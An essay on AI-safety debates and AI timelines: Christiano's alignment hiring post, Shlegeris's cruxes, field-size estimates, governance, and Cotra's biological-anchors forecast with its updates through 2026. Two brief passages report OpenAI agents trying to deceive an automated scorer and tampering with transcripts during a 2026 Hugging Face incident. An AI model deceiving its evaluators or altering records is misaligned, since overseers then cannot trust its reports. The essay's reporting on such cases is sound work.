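Garfinkel did not accept that GPT-3 was a counterexample. He wrote that its goal, so far as it had one, was to produce text that would be unsurprising on the internet, and that training had given it this goal along with the skill to pursue it. To make it write better-than-human novels, developers would have to change both the goal and the skill. They would also need some alignment technique, because nobody can write down a formula for the quality of a novel. Asked separately about forecasts based on computing hardware, Garfinkel gave them little weight. He doubted that hardware alone would be enough to automate everything people do, a view that differed from Gwern's.

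### Christiano's advertisement

In the autumn Paul Christiano, who led a team at OpenAI working on this kind of technique, advertised for staff on the EA Forum and LessWrong. His post, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, says that GPT-3 was similar enough to "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built by scaling up existing methods, for his team to study the main alignment problems without speculative analogies. OpenAI was already selling access to the model. Customers wanted it to help them, but OpenAI had trained it to continue text from the internet, and the mismatch was costing the company money. Garfinkel had predicted that developers would have such commercial reasons to work on alignment.

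Christiano wrote that success would directly reduce existential risk, and that he thought the work was "the real thing" rather than a warm-up problem. His team had already fine-tuned GPT-3 using learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and those predictions serve as the reward for training the first model.

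The team divided its work in three:

- 20 per cent went on applying basic alignment methods to the product that customers used.
- 60 per cent went on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. The team was training models to summarise texts longer than its human trainers had time to read, with weaker models checking shorter passages to help people oversee the stronger one.
- 20 per cent went on problems that nobody yet knew how to oversee, including experiments in which people debated each other. Christiano thought the biggest open question here was how human overseers could make use of knowledge that a model had picked up in training and they lacked.

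A reader on the EA Forum asked how GPT-3, or a larger version of it, could threaten humanity. Christiano answered that people could give such a model a situation and a desired result and ask which action would bring it about. They could already ask GPT-3 for wording that would get a visitor to subscribe to a newsletter, and improve its answers by training it on what real customers did. Many people would use a more powerful model this way. He feared that such systems would become much better than humans at steering the future while none of them was trying to help people get what they want. This could happen without a single scheming agent of the kind central to Ord's chapter. The reader then asked how anyone could define or measure alignment in a system that was not really an agent. The post suggests the practical test of whether the model tries to help the person using it, but this is much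 easier to check for newsletter wording than for a plan nobody fully understands.

Much of the other discussion on the EA Forum was about whether job advertisements belonged there. One user had thought they didn't, because they had once had to take some down. The lead moderator said occasional advertisements were welcome, especially if they led people to discuss an organisation's work.

Christiano had moved from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast. In August 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) still gave learning from human feedback a central place, alongside AI that helps people evaluate other AI. The company now hoped to build a system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems. Three months later, it released ChatGPT, which it had trained with human feedback. The method made language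 models far more useful. But in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to deceive an automated scorer, which suggests that the harder problem of oversight was still unsolved.

### Time for a doctorate

A person who wanted one of Christiano's research jobs might first spend five years on a doctorate in machine learning. Garfinkel remembered people seriously asking, a few years earlier, whether to encourage this, since AGI might arrive before the students graduated. Daniel remembered only a joke from a 2016 conference in Oxford, where Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, dodged a question about his timelines by saying there would be time to finish a PhD. Shah had heard the worry and wondered whether it was more common around San Francisco than in Europe. A student who started in 2017 would have finished at about the time ChatGPT came out, so advice to skip the PhD because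 AGI might come first was wrong for that generation.

Researchers could enter AI safety from fields other than machine learning. Shah had been a doctoral student in programming languages, Adam Gleave had worked on distributed systems, and Christiano's doctorate was in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected they had all taken up machine learning because they disagreed with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) more abstract approach. He objected to the common story that people who like mathematics join MIRI, people who like machine learning join a company, and each side's opinions follow from its training.

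Timelines also affected people's decisions about whether to enter the field at all. Asya Bergal, of the research group AI Impacts, gave a talk, later posted to the EA Forum, on whether the chance of human-level AI within 20 years was below 5 per cent. She thought a firm yes would affect what effective altruists should do.

### Shlegeris's five conditions

In February 2020, before GPT-3, the MIRI researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020) set out the full case for his own job in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, an edited talk to students at Stanford. He listed five claims that had to be true for the case to hold, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

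| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| AGI would transform a world like today's | 95% |
| It may well come within 50 years, before anything else as drastic | 60% |
| Work done now can help | 70% |
| Developers will use good solutions | 70% |
| His own research is the right kind | 50% |
| **Product** | **about 14%** |

Shlegeris estimated the timing with Laplace's rule of succession, a way of estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* years of failure, the rule gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that the next *m* years will also fail. With 60 years of AI research behind and 50 ahead, the chance of failure is 61/111, which leaves a 45 per cent chance of AGI (Shlegeris said around 40). His own estimate was about 70 per cent, mainly because many more bright students were going into the field. A commenter pointed out that the rule assumes a 50 per cent chance of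 success in the first year. By the same rule, someone who invents a new demon and fails to summon it for one year would have a 96 per cent chance of summoning it in the next 50. The rule therefore gives little support to any particular date.

Shlegeris thought people accepted the third claim too easily. He argued that the designers of a Mars ship will think to pack enough food without being warned, and he could name hardly any case of someone usefully solving a technical problem 20 years early. In favour of starting now, he said that he did not know how to use even an infinitely fast computer safely to design a drug, and that aligning real machine-learning systems can only be harder. He also compared alignment to computer security, which is much easier to build in at the start than to add at the end.

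Matthew Barnett was unconvinced, because he thought a person in 2010 could have said almost nothing useful about aligning the systems of 2020. He also thought safety engineering usually depends on small details of a finished design. The history since then partly supports him, as language models displaced the game-playing agents that many earlier arguments were about. But early work on real systems was still useful, even when they were the wrong systems. Christiano and colleagues tested learning from human feedback on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, and the method carried over to language models.

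On the fourth claim, Shlegeris believed that developers would more likely than not build an aligned system if it cost only 10 per cent more. He was much less hopeful if it took three extra years. Neel Nanda replied that companies spend very little on computer security and would be least likely to pay to fix subtle problems, where outside research would make the most difference.

Another reader asked what the 14 per cent measured. It is Shlegeris's figure for the chance that all five of his reasons hold. Gordon Worley estimated something different, the chance that any one person's safety work does good. He put it below 1 per cent but thought the work worthwhile because so much was at stake. Shah's case for the work did not depend on the last three reasons. He thought that research done now also trains people, earns the field credibility with developers and shows which systems are too risky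 to build. The chance that the first two reasons both hold is 57 per cent, but that figure does not measure how likely those benefits are.

Shlegeris openly described how he had chosen between MIRI and Christiano, who was also looking for help. MIRI wanted his skill in functional programming, while Christiano needed people good at machine learning. Christiano told him his work would be four times less valuable at MIRI. Shlegeris thought that Christiano and MIRI's two leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, were all much cleverer than he was, so he went with the two who favoured MIRI. This is an example of the deference that Garfinkel complained about in July. By the time of the talk, Shlegeris had moved towards Christiano's views on many points, but he stayed at MIRI because his skills suited it. He later co-founded Redwood Research, which runs experiments on machine-learning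 systems.

### How many people were already working on it

In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on making AI safe, and many people had chosen the field because it was so neglected. In July 2020 a doctoral student posting as technicalities challenged that figure on the EA Forum in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and some studied related problems, such as how to make systems reliable or see how they reach their answers. The post counts the relevant share of their work and discounts it by 80 per cent because these academics were not aiming at AGI. It still puts their contribution on the same scale as that of the effective altruists.

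The conclusion depends heavily on the discount. With 84,000 academics and a discount of 80 per cent, only 0.6 per cent of their work would have to be relevant to match 100 dedicated researchers. At 99 per cent, the share would have to be 12 per cent. Shlegeris argued for a discount much larger than 80 per cent because he thought alignment needed people who were deliberately trying to solve it, and he credited effective altruists with about 70 per cent of the useful work. He also noted that the post's author listed nine academic contributions from two decades but considered two that effective altruists made in 2019 alone more significant. Another commenter observed that nobody calls animal welfare crowded just because thousands of academics study animals.

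According to the post, an 80,000 Hours discussion group on AI safety had 400 members, almost all of them junior, and the field seemed short of people able to train them. Universities have plenty of senior researchers, but Shlegeris answered that most supervisors of safety students had little of use to say about long-term alignment. If so, the shortage was worse than it would appear from a count of senior researchers.

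*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, also on the EA Forum, scored research areas to help people choose a topic, though its author called the scores entirely subjective. Work on making systems cope with unfamiliar data got 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, and the author expected its neglect score to fall from 3 in 2020 to 1 in 2030. Agent foundations, the abstract theory associated with MIRI, got 3 for helpfulness and 8 for neglect. A later LessWrong post, *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, shows how growth in the field makes a doctorate more attractive to prospective students, because universities offer alignment careers, but also less attractive, because more people are already doing that kind of research.

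### Broad work and governance

Aird had asked in April whether Ord's table should change people's careers. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he noted that Ord's estimates for unforeseen and "other" human-made risks were 33 and 20 times his estimate for nuclear war. That seemed to favour work that helps against many dangers at once, such as research on priorities, better decision-making in institutions, or building up effective altruism itself. He cautioned that the table covers only the size of each risk, not how easily people can reduce it or how many jobs there are. His argument was mainly a reason to move away from work on nuclear war and climate change, since Ord's figure for AI was still nearly twice those for unforeseen and other risks combined.

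Governance was another route. In *AI governance*, posted to the EA Forum on 17 September, Allan Dafoe (2020) argued for a broad portfolio of research and policy work, because nobody knew what form the problem would take. Dafoe led the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). He wanted a community that worked across policy areas because they affect one another. His example, in the copy on FHI's site, is competition law, which affects rivalry between great powers and is affected by it. He expected the field to become one of the most important in the world, but GovAI ended 2020 with only nine core researchers and 21 affiliates.

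Garfinkel told readers without technical degrees that they could do useful governance work if they learned the basics of machine learning. He thought technical safety might be more tractable than governance, because some amount of research would probably solve it, while preventing a dangerous contest between states might take stronger international institutions than had ever existed. Critics on the forum later complained that governance research had become too abstract and seldom commented on actual laws, which suggests that the field lacked people who could draft and argue for specific rules more than it lacked theorists.

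The technical jobs have changed more. Christiano wanted engineers to build software for experiments, monitor training runs and organise about 70 people who gave feedback. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so programming is less likely to hold back safety research, but checking the results may. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had plenty of AI labour and still found the tampering with transcripts only late in their visit. But one hurried investigation cannot show what the whole field lacks, and more time at OpenAI might have helped as much as more staff.

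## Ajeya Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

Ord had based his one-in-two chance of AGI within a century largely on expert opinion. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, tried to calculate a date instead. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted the draft of more than 200 pages to LessWrong on 18 September. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a very powerful AI system and when somebody would be able to pay for it. She wrote most of the draft before July, so GPT-3 came out as she was finishing.

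She forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined it more exactly as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

### How much compute training would take

Cotra measured compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and asked how many it would take to train one transformative model with the methods of 2020. Nobody had built such a model, but the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she looked for ways to estimate how much computation had gone into "training" it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains her six answers, the biological anchors, in a 2022 guide to the draft.

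The lowest anchor counts the activity of one brain from birth to the age of 32. Cotra thought it was probably too low, because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The highest anchor counts everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons evolved. She assumed for this estimate that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm.

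Three anchors in between start from a neural network that computes about as much as a brain in each "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much data as a person takes in during one second. For text, that is three or four words. Bigger networks need more data points to train on, and the anchors differ in how long each data point lasts. Cotra called this the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A second is enough to judge how well a model predicts the next word, but judging how well it runs a research project might take months. Her short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium one to about 12 days and the long one to about 32 years. The genome anchor also starts from the brain's processing speed, but gives the model only as many parameters as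 the human genome has bytes, and assumes long horizons because feedback in evolution is slow.

The table gives her median for each anchor, its weight, and how fast and how far she expected better algorithms to reduce the requirement by 2100.

| Anchor | FLOP needed in 2020 | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
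| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 15% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 20% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| All six anchors far too low | – | 10% | – | – |

Epoch AI's guide gives 10³² for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long one. The differences are small on a scale that spans 13 powers of ten.

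In the short-horizon case, Cotra's median model needs about 22 trillion data points. At an average of 32 subjective seconds each, that comes to 7 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or 22 million years of experience. At roughly 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, training takes about 10³¹ FLOP. Making the horizon a thousand times longer raises the total about a thousandfold, and Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

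### When somebody could pay for it

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP of compute in 2020 and that the price would halve every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and that cost to double every two years afterwards, up to a ceiling of 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. She based the ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

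GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, is 100 billion times higher. The next table shows that anchor over time, with American GDP set at $21 trillion in 2020 and growing 3 per cent a year.

| Year | Largest training budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP affordable | FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |
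| 2030 | $6 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10³² |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 × 10³² |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2044 | $430 billion | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

On these assumptions, training becomes affordable in 2044. Cotra used a wide spread of values around each median, calculated the chance that each anchor's requirement would be affordable in a given year, and took the weighted average. According to Epoch AI, this gave a chance of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. Her own summary was about 15 per cent by 2036, with a median near 2050. She thought the method overstated the chance for early years, because regulation or some other obstacle might get in the way, and understated it for later years, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

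### How the forecast reached the EA Forum

Cotra asked LessWrong readers for comments and asked them not to spread her graphs on social media, since the numbers were still changing and did not represent Open Philanthropy's official view. An EA Forum moderator came across her LessWrong post much later and copied it to the Forum on 15 December, where it has 35 karma and no comments.

Those figures understate the interest, because a forecasting newsletter on the EA Forum had already linked to the draft on 1 October. On LessWrong, one reader called the draft the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and compared it to a climate model. The reader thought people should put their own numbers into it rather than average its forecast with those from other methods. For example, someone who believed that data was the real bottleneck could raise the compute requirement and make it fall more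 slowly.

Forum users discussed the forecast early in 2021, when Cotra's AMA drew about 105 comments. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose own median was around 2032, suspected that persuading everyone to move from 2050 to 2032 would hardly change what they worked on. Cotra disagreed, saying the difference would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities and should affect many people early in their careers. She thought she and Kokotajlo differed mainly in their intuitions about how much weight each anchor deserved, and that new facts rarely settle such disagreements.

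Kokotajlo also asked what would have happened if transformative AI arrived in 2025. Cotra answered that she would probably have been wrong about the size of the model and about the horizon, and that a horizon of about one token (a word or piece of a word) would have been enough. She guessed that such a system would be a scaled-up predictor of language or code, perhaps with some planning or search added, and that a coding model might rapidly train its own successors. Transformative AI did not arrive in 2025, but AI systems that write code became central to the timelines debate.

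### Rival anchors and new paradigms

The economist David Roodman, who had reviewed an earlier version of the draft in April 2020, objected that the anchors contradict one another and that averaging them throws information away. If they are all uncertain measurements of one quantity, the usual Bayesian method is to multiply the probability distributions and rescale the result, which favours values that every measurement allows. For two equally uncertain bell curves centred on 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹, the combined estimate would be about 10³⁴·⁵, even if that value were unlikely under both curves. Roodman wanted one model that reconciled the anchors, rather than a mechanical application of this formula. In that model, a lifetime of learning would be nested inside a longer search for good designs, as happens in both evolution and AI research.

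Commenters on the EA Forum replied that the anchors are competing hypotheses about what the first transformative system will need. A short horizon and a long one cannot both be right, so it makes sense to average them by probability but not to multiply them. The commenters were right about the arithmetic, but Roodman's nested model still has an advantage, because he tries to explain how much of evolution's work engineers would have to repeat, while Cotra assigned weights to the possible answers.

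Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI rejected the whole approach in late 2021. He argued that the computation in a brain or in evolution does not constrain how people will build AI, because engineers are not copying either process and a new method could drastically change how much computation is needed. He also argued that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first. In *Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander writes that Yudkowsky reluctantly placed the computation needed for training somewhere between that of a human childhood and that of evolution. That range spans 13 powers of ten, so it hardly narrows the date.

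Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes, he defended it as a way to set limits on the date. If brute force would be enough by a certain year, cleverer methods should get there sooner. This is a good answer to the charge that the method is useless, but it somewhat weakens the 2050 median. The upper limit is uncertain too. An EA Forum post, *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, points out that the anchor counts only animals' nervous systems, while repeating evolution would also require simulating their environments.

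### Cotra's update in 2022

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022). She gave a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050.

Her main reason was that she had required too much of a transformative model. She had pictured one that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, including most scientific research. She now thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon produce others that could do the rest. Programming also seemed learnable with short horizons, which made the anchors that required less compute more likely. She had given weight to long horizons because she thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and she now expected that ability to come later.

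She also corrected her starting figure for FLOP per dollar, which was nearly ten times too low. In the medium-horizon example, that correction alone brings the date forward from 2044 to 2040. Other reasons were that progress in deep learning had not stalled, that models had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks, and that profitable AI would attract more investment in research than her fixed trends allowed.

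DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model, by contrast, gave a reason to expect AI later. It suggested that training data should grow in proportion to a model's size, faster than Cotra had assumed, so a brain-sized model would need more compute. A commenter found it odd that a discovery about how to train models more efficiently should delay the forecast. It does so because the model's size is fixed by comparison with the brain, and a forecast that fixed the level of performance instead would predict AI sooner.

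### Efficiency and compute since 2020

Cotra wrote in her draft that she had spent less time on algorithmic efficiency than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match one 2012 classifier fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards transformative AI because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but could not yet measure progress on a system that did not exist.

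Later estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. Over six years, small differences in the annual rate compound into very large differences in the total gain.

| Assumed rate of improvement | Gain over six years |
|---|---|
| Cotra, doubling every 3 years | 4-fold |
| Cotra, doubling every 2 years | 8-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown, doubling every 16 months | 23-fold |
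| Threefold a year | 729-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, sixfold a year | about 47,000-fold |

The last figure exceeds the total improvement that Cotra allowed by 2100 for every anchor except evolution. But the two rates may measure different things. Hers describes the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed goal that nobody had yet reached. The newer rate comes from benchmark scores, which can rise faster than a system's usefulness at real work.

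The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI data that Scott Alexander used in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective. He found that Cotra had been fairly close on spending and the price of compute, and that her one large mistake was on efficiency. The anchors mattered less than critics had expected. He thought the most plausible one was a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, and using it alone barely changes the forecast because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. If Cotra's limit on total improvement is removed, a threefold annual gain moves the date in the medium-horizon example from 2044 to 2033, and a sixfold gain moves it to 2029. Alexander cites a similar recalculation that gave 2030 for a later model built on Cotra's.

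Alexander also credits Yudkowsky for being right that AI would come sooner than the 2050s, although the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. He credits a second critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, with noticing that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Cotra had used single values for the rates of progress in efficiency and price. If she had used a range for each, her forecast would have given early dates more probability.

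Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is under a quarter of what Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to use. Kaplan says recent gains have come mostly from algorithmic progress, whereas Alexander attributes the improvement since 2020 mainly to compute. Kaplan's figures cover only one company, but they make it hard to explain the speed of progress by larger training runs alone.

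A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would be worth 8 × 10²⁶ in 2020 terms at Cotra's faster rate of algorithmic progress, still below the lifetime anchor. At the rate of sixfold a year, it would be worth about 5 × 10³⁰, far above the lifetime anchor and about half the short-horizon anchor. The world economy is not yet doubling every two and a half years, so if the higher rate applies, the lifetime anchor was too low and Cotra was right to give it only 5 per cent of the weight.

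### AI that speeds up AI research

Cotra now works at METR, and her recent forecasts concern how quickly AI will automate AI research. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10 per cent chance of near-full automation that year. She also expected that by December the best systems would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March she considered that much too cautious, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) she raised the figure to more than 100 hours, because a model released in February had already reached about 12 hours. She added that very few jobs are inherently year-long tasks, since people can break most of them into shorter pieces. That counts against the long-horizon anchor, which had a fifth of the weight in her 2020 forecast.

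Her latest statement is stronger. METR investigators found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace had continued. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more productive the researchers must have become. Progress also comes from training compute, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour must have become four to nine times more productive, and Cotra raised this to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra wrote on 6 November that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation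 implies superintelligence within a year. That is much earlier than 2050, though she did not present it as her own median.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project reached a similar conclusion four days later. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that an AI better at AI research than the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow things down.

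Others think the evidence supports less than this. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR had measured progress in AI research, and that systems might still lack the data to become expert in other fields. He also thought more compute for experiments had probably caused some of the acceleration. METR withheld much of the evidence it found most informative at Anthropic, so outsiders cannot easily check how much of the acceleration AI caused. The researcher Ege Erdil, debating Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040, the year Cotra had given in 2022 for transformative AI.
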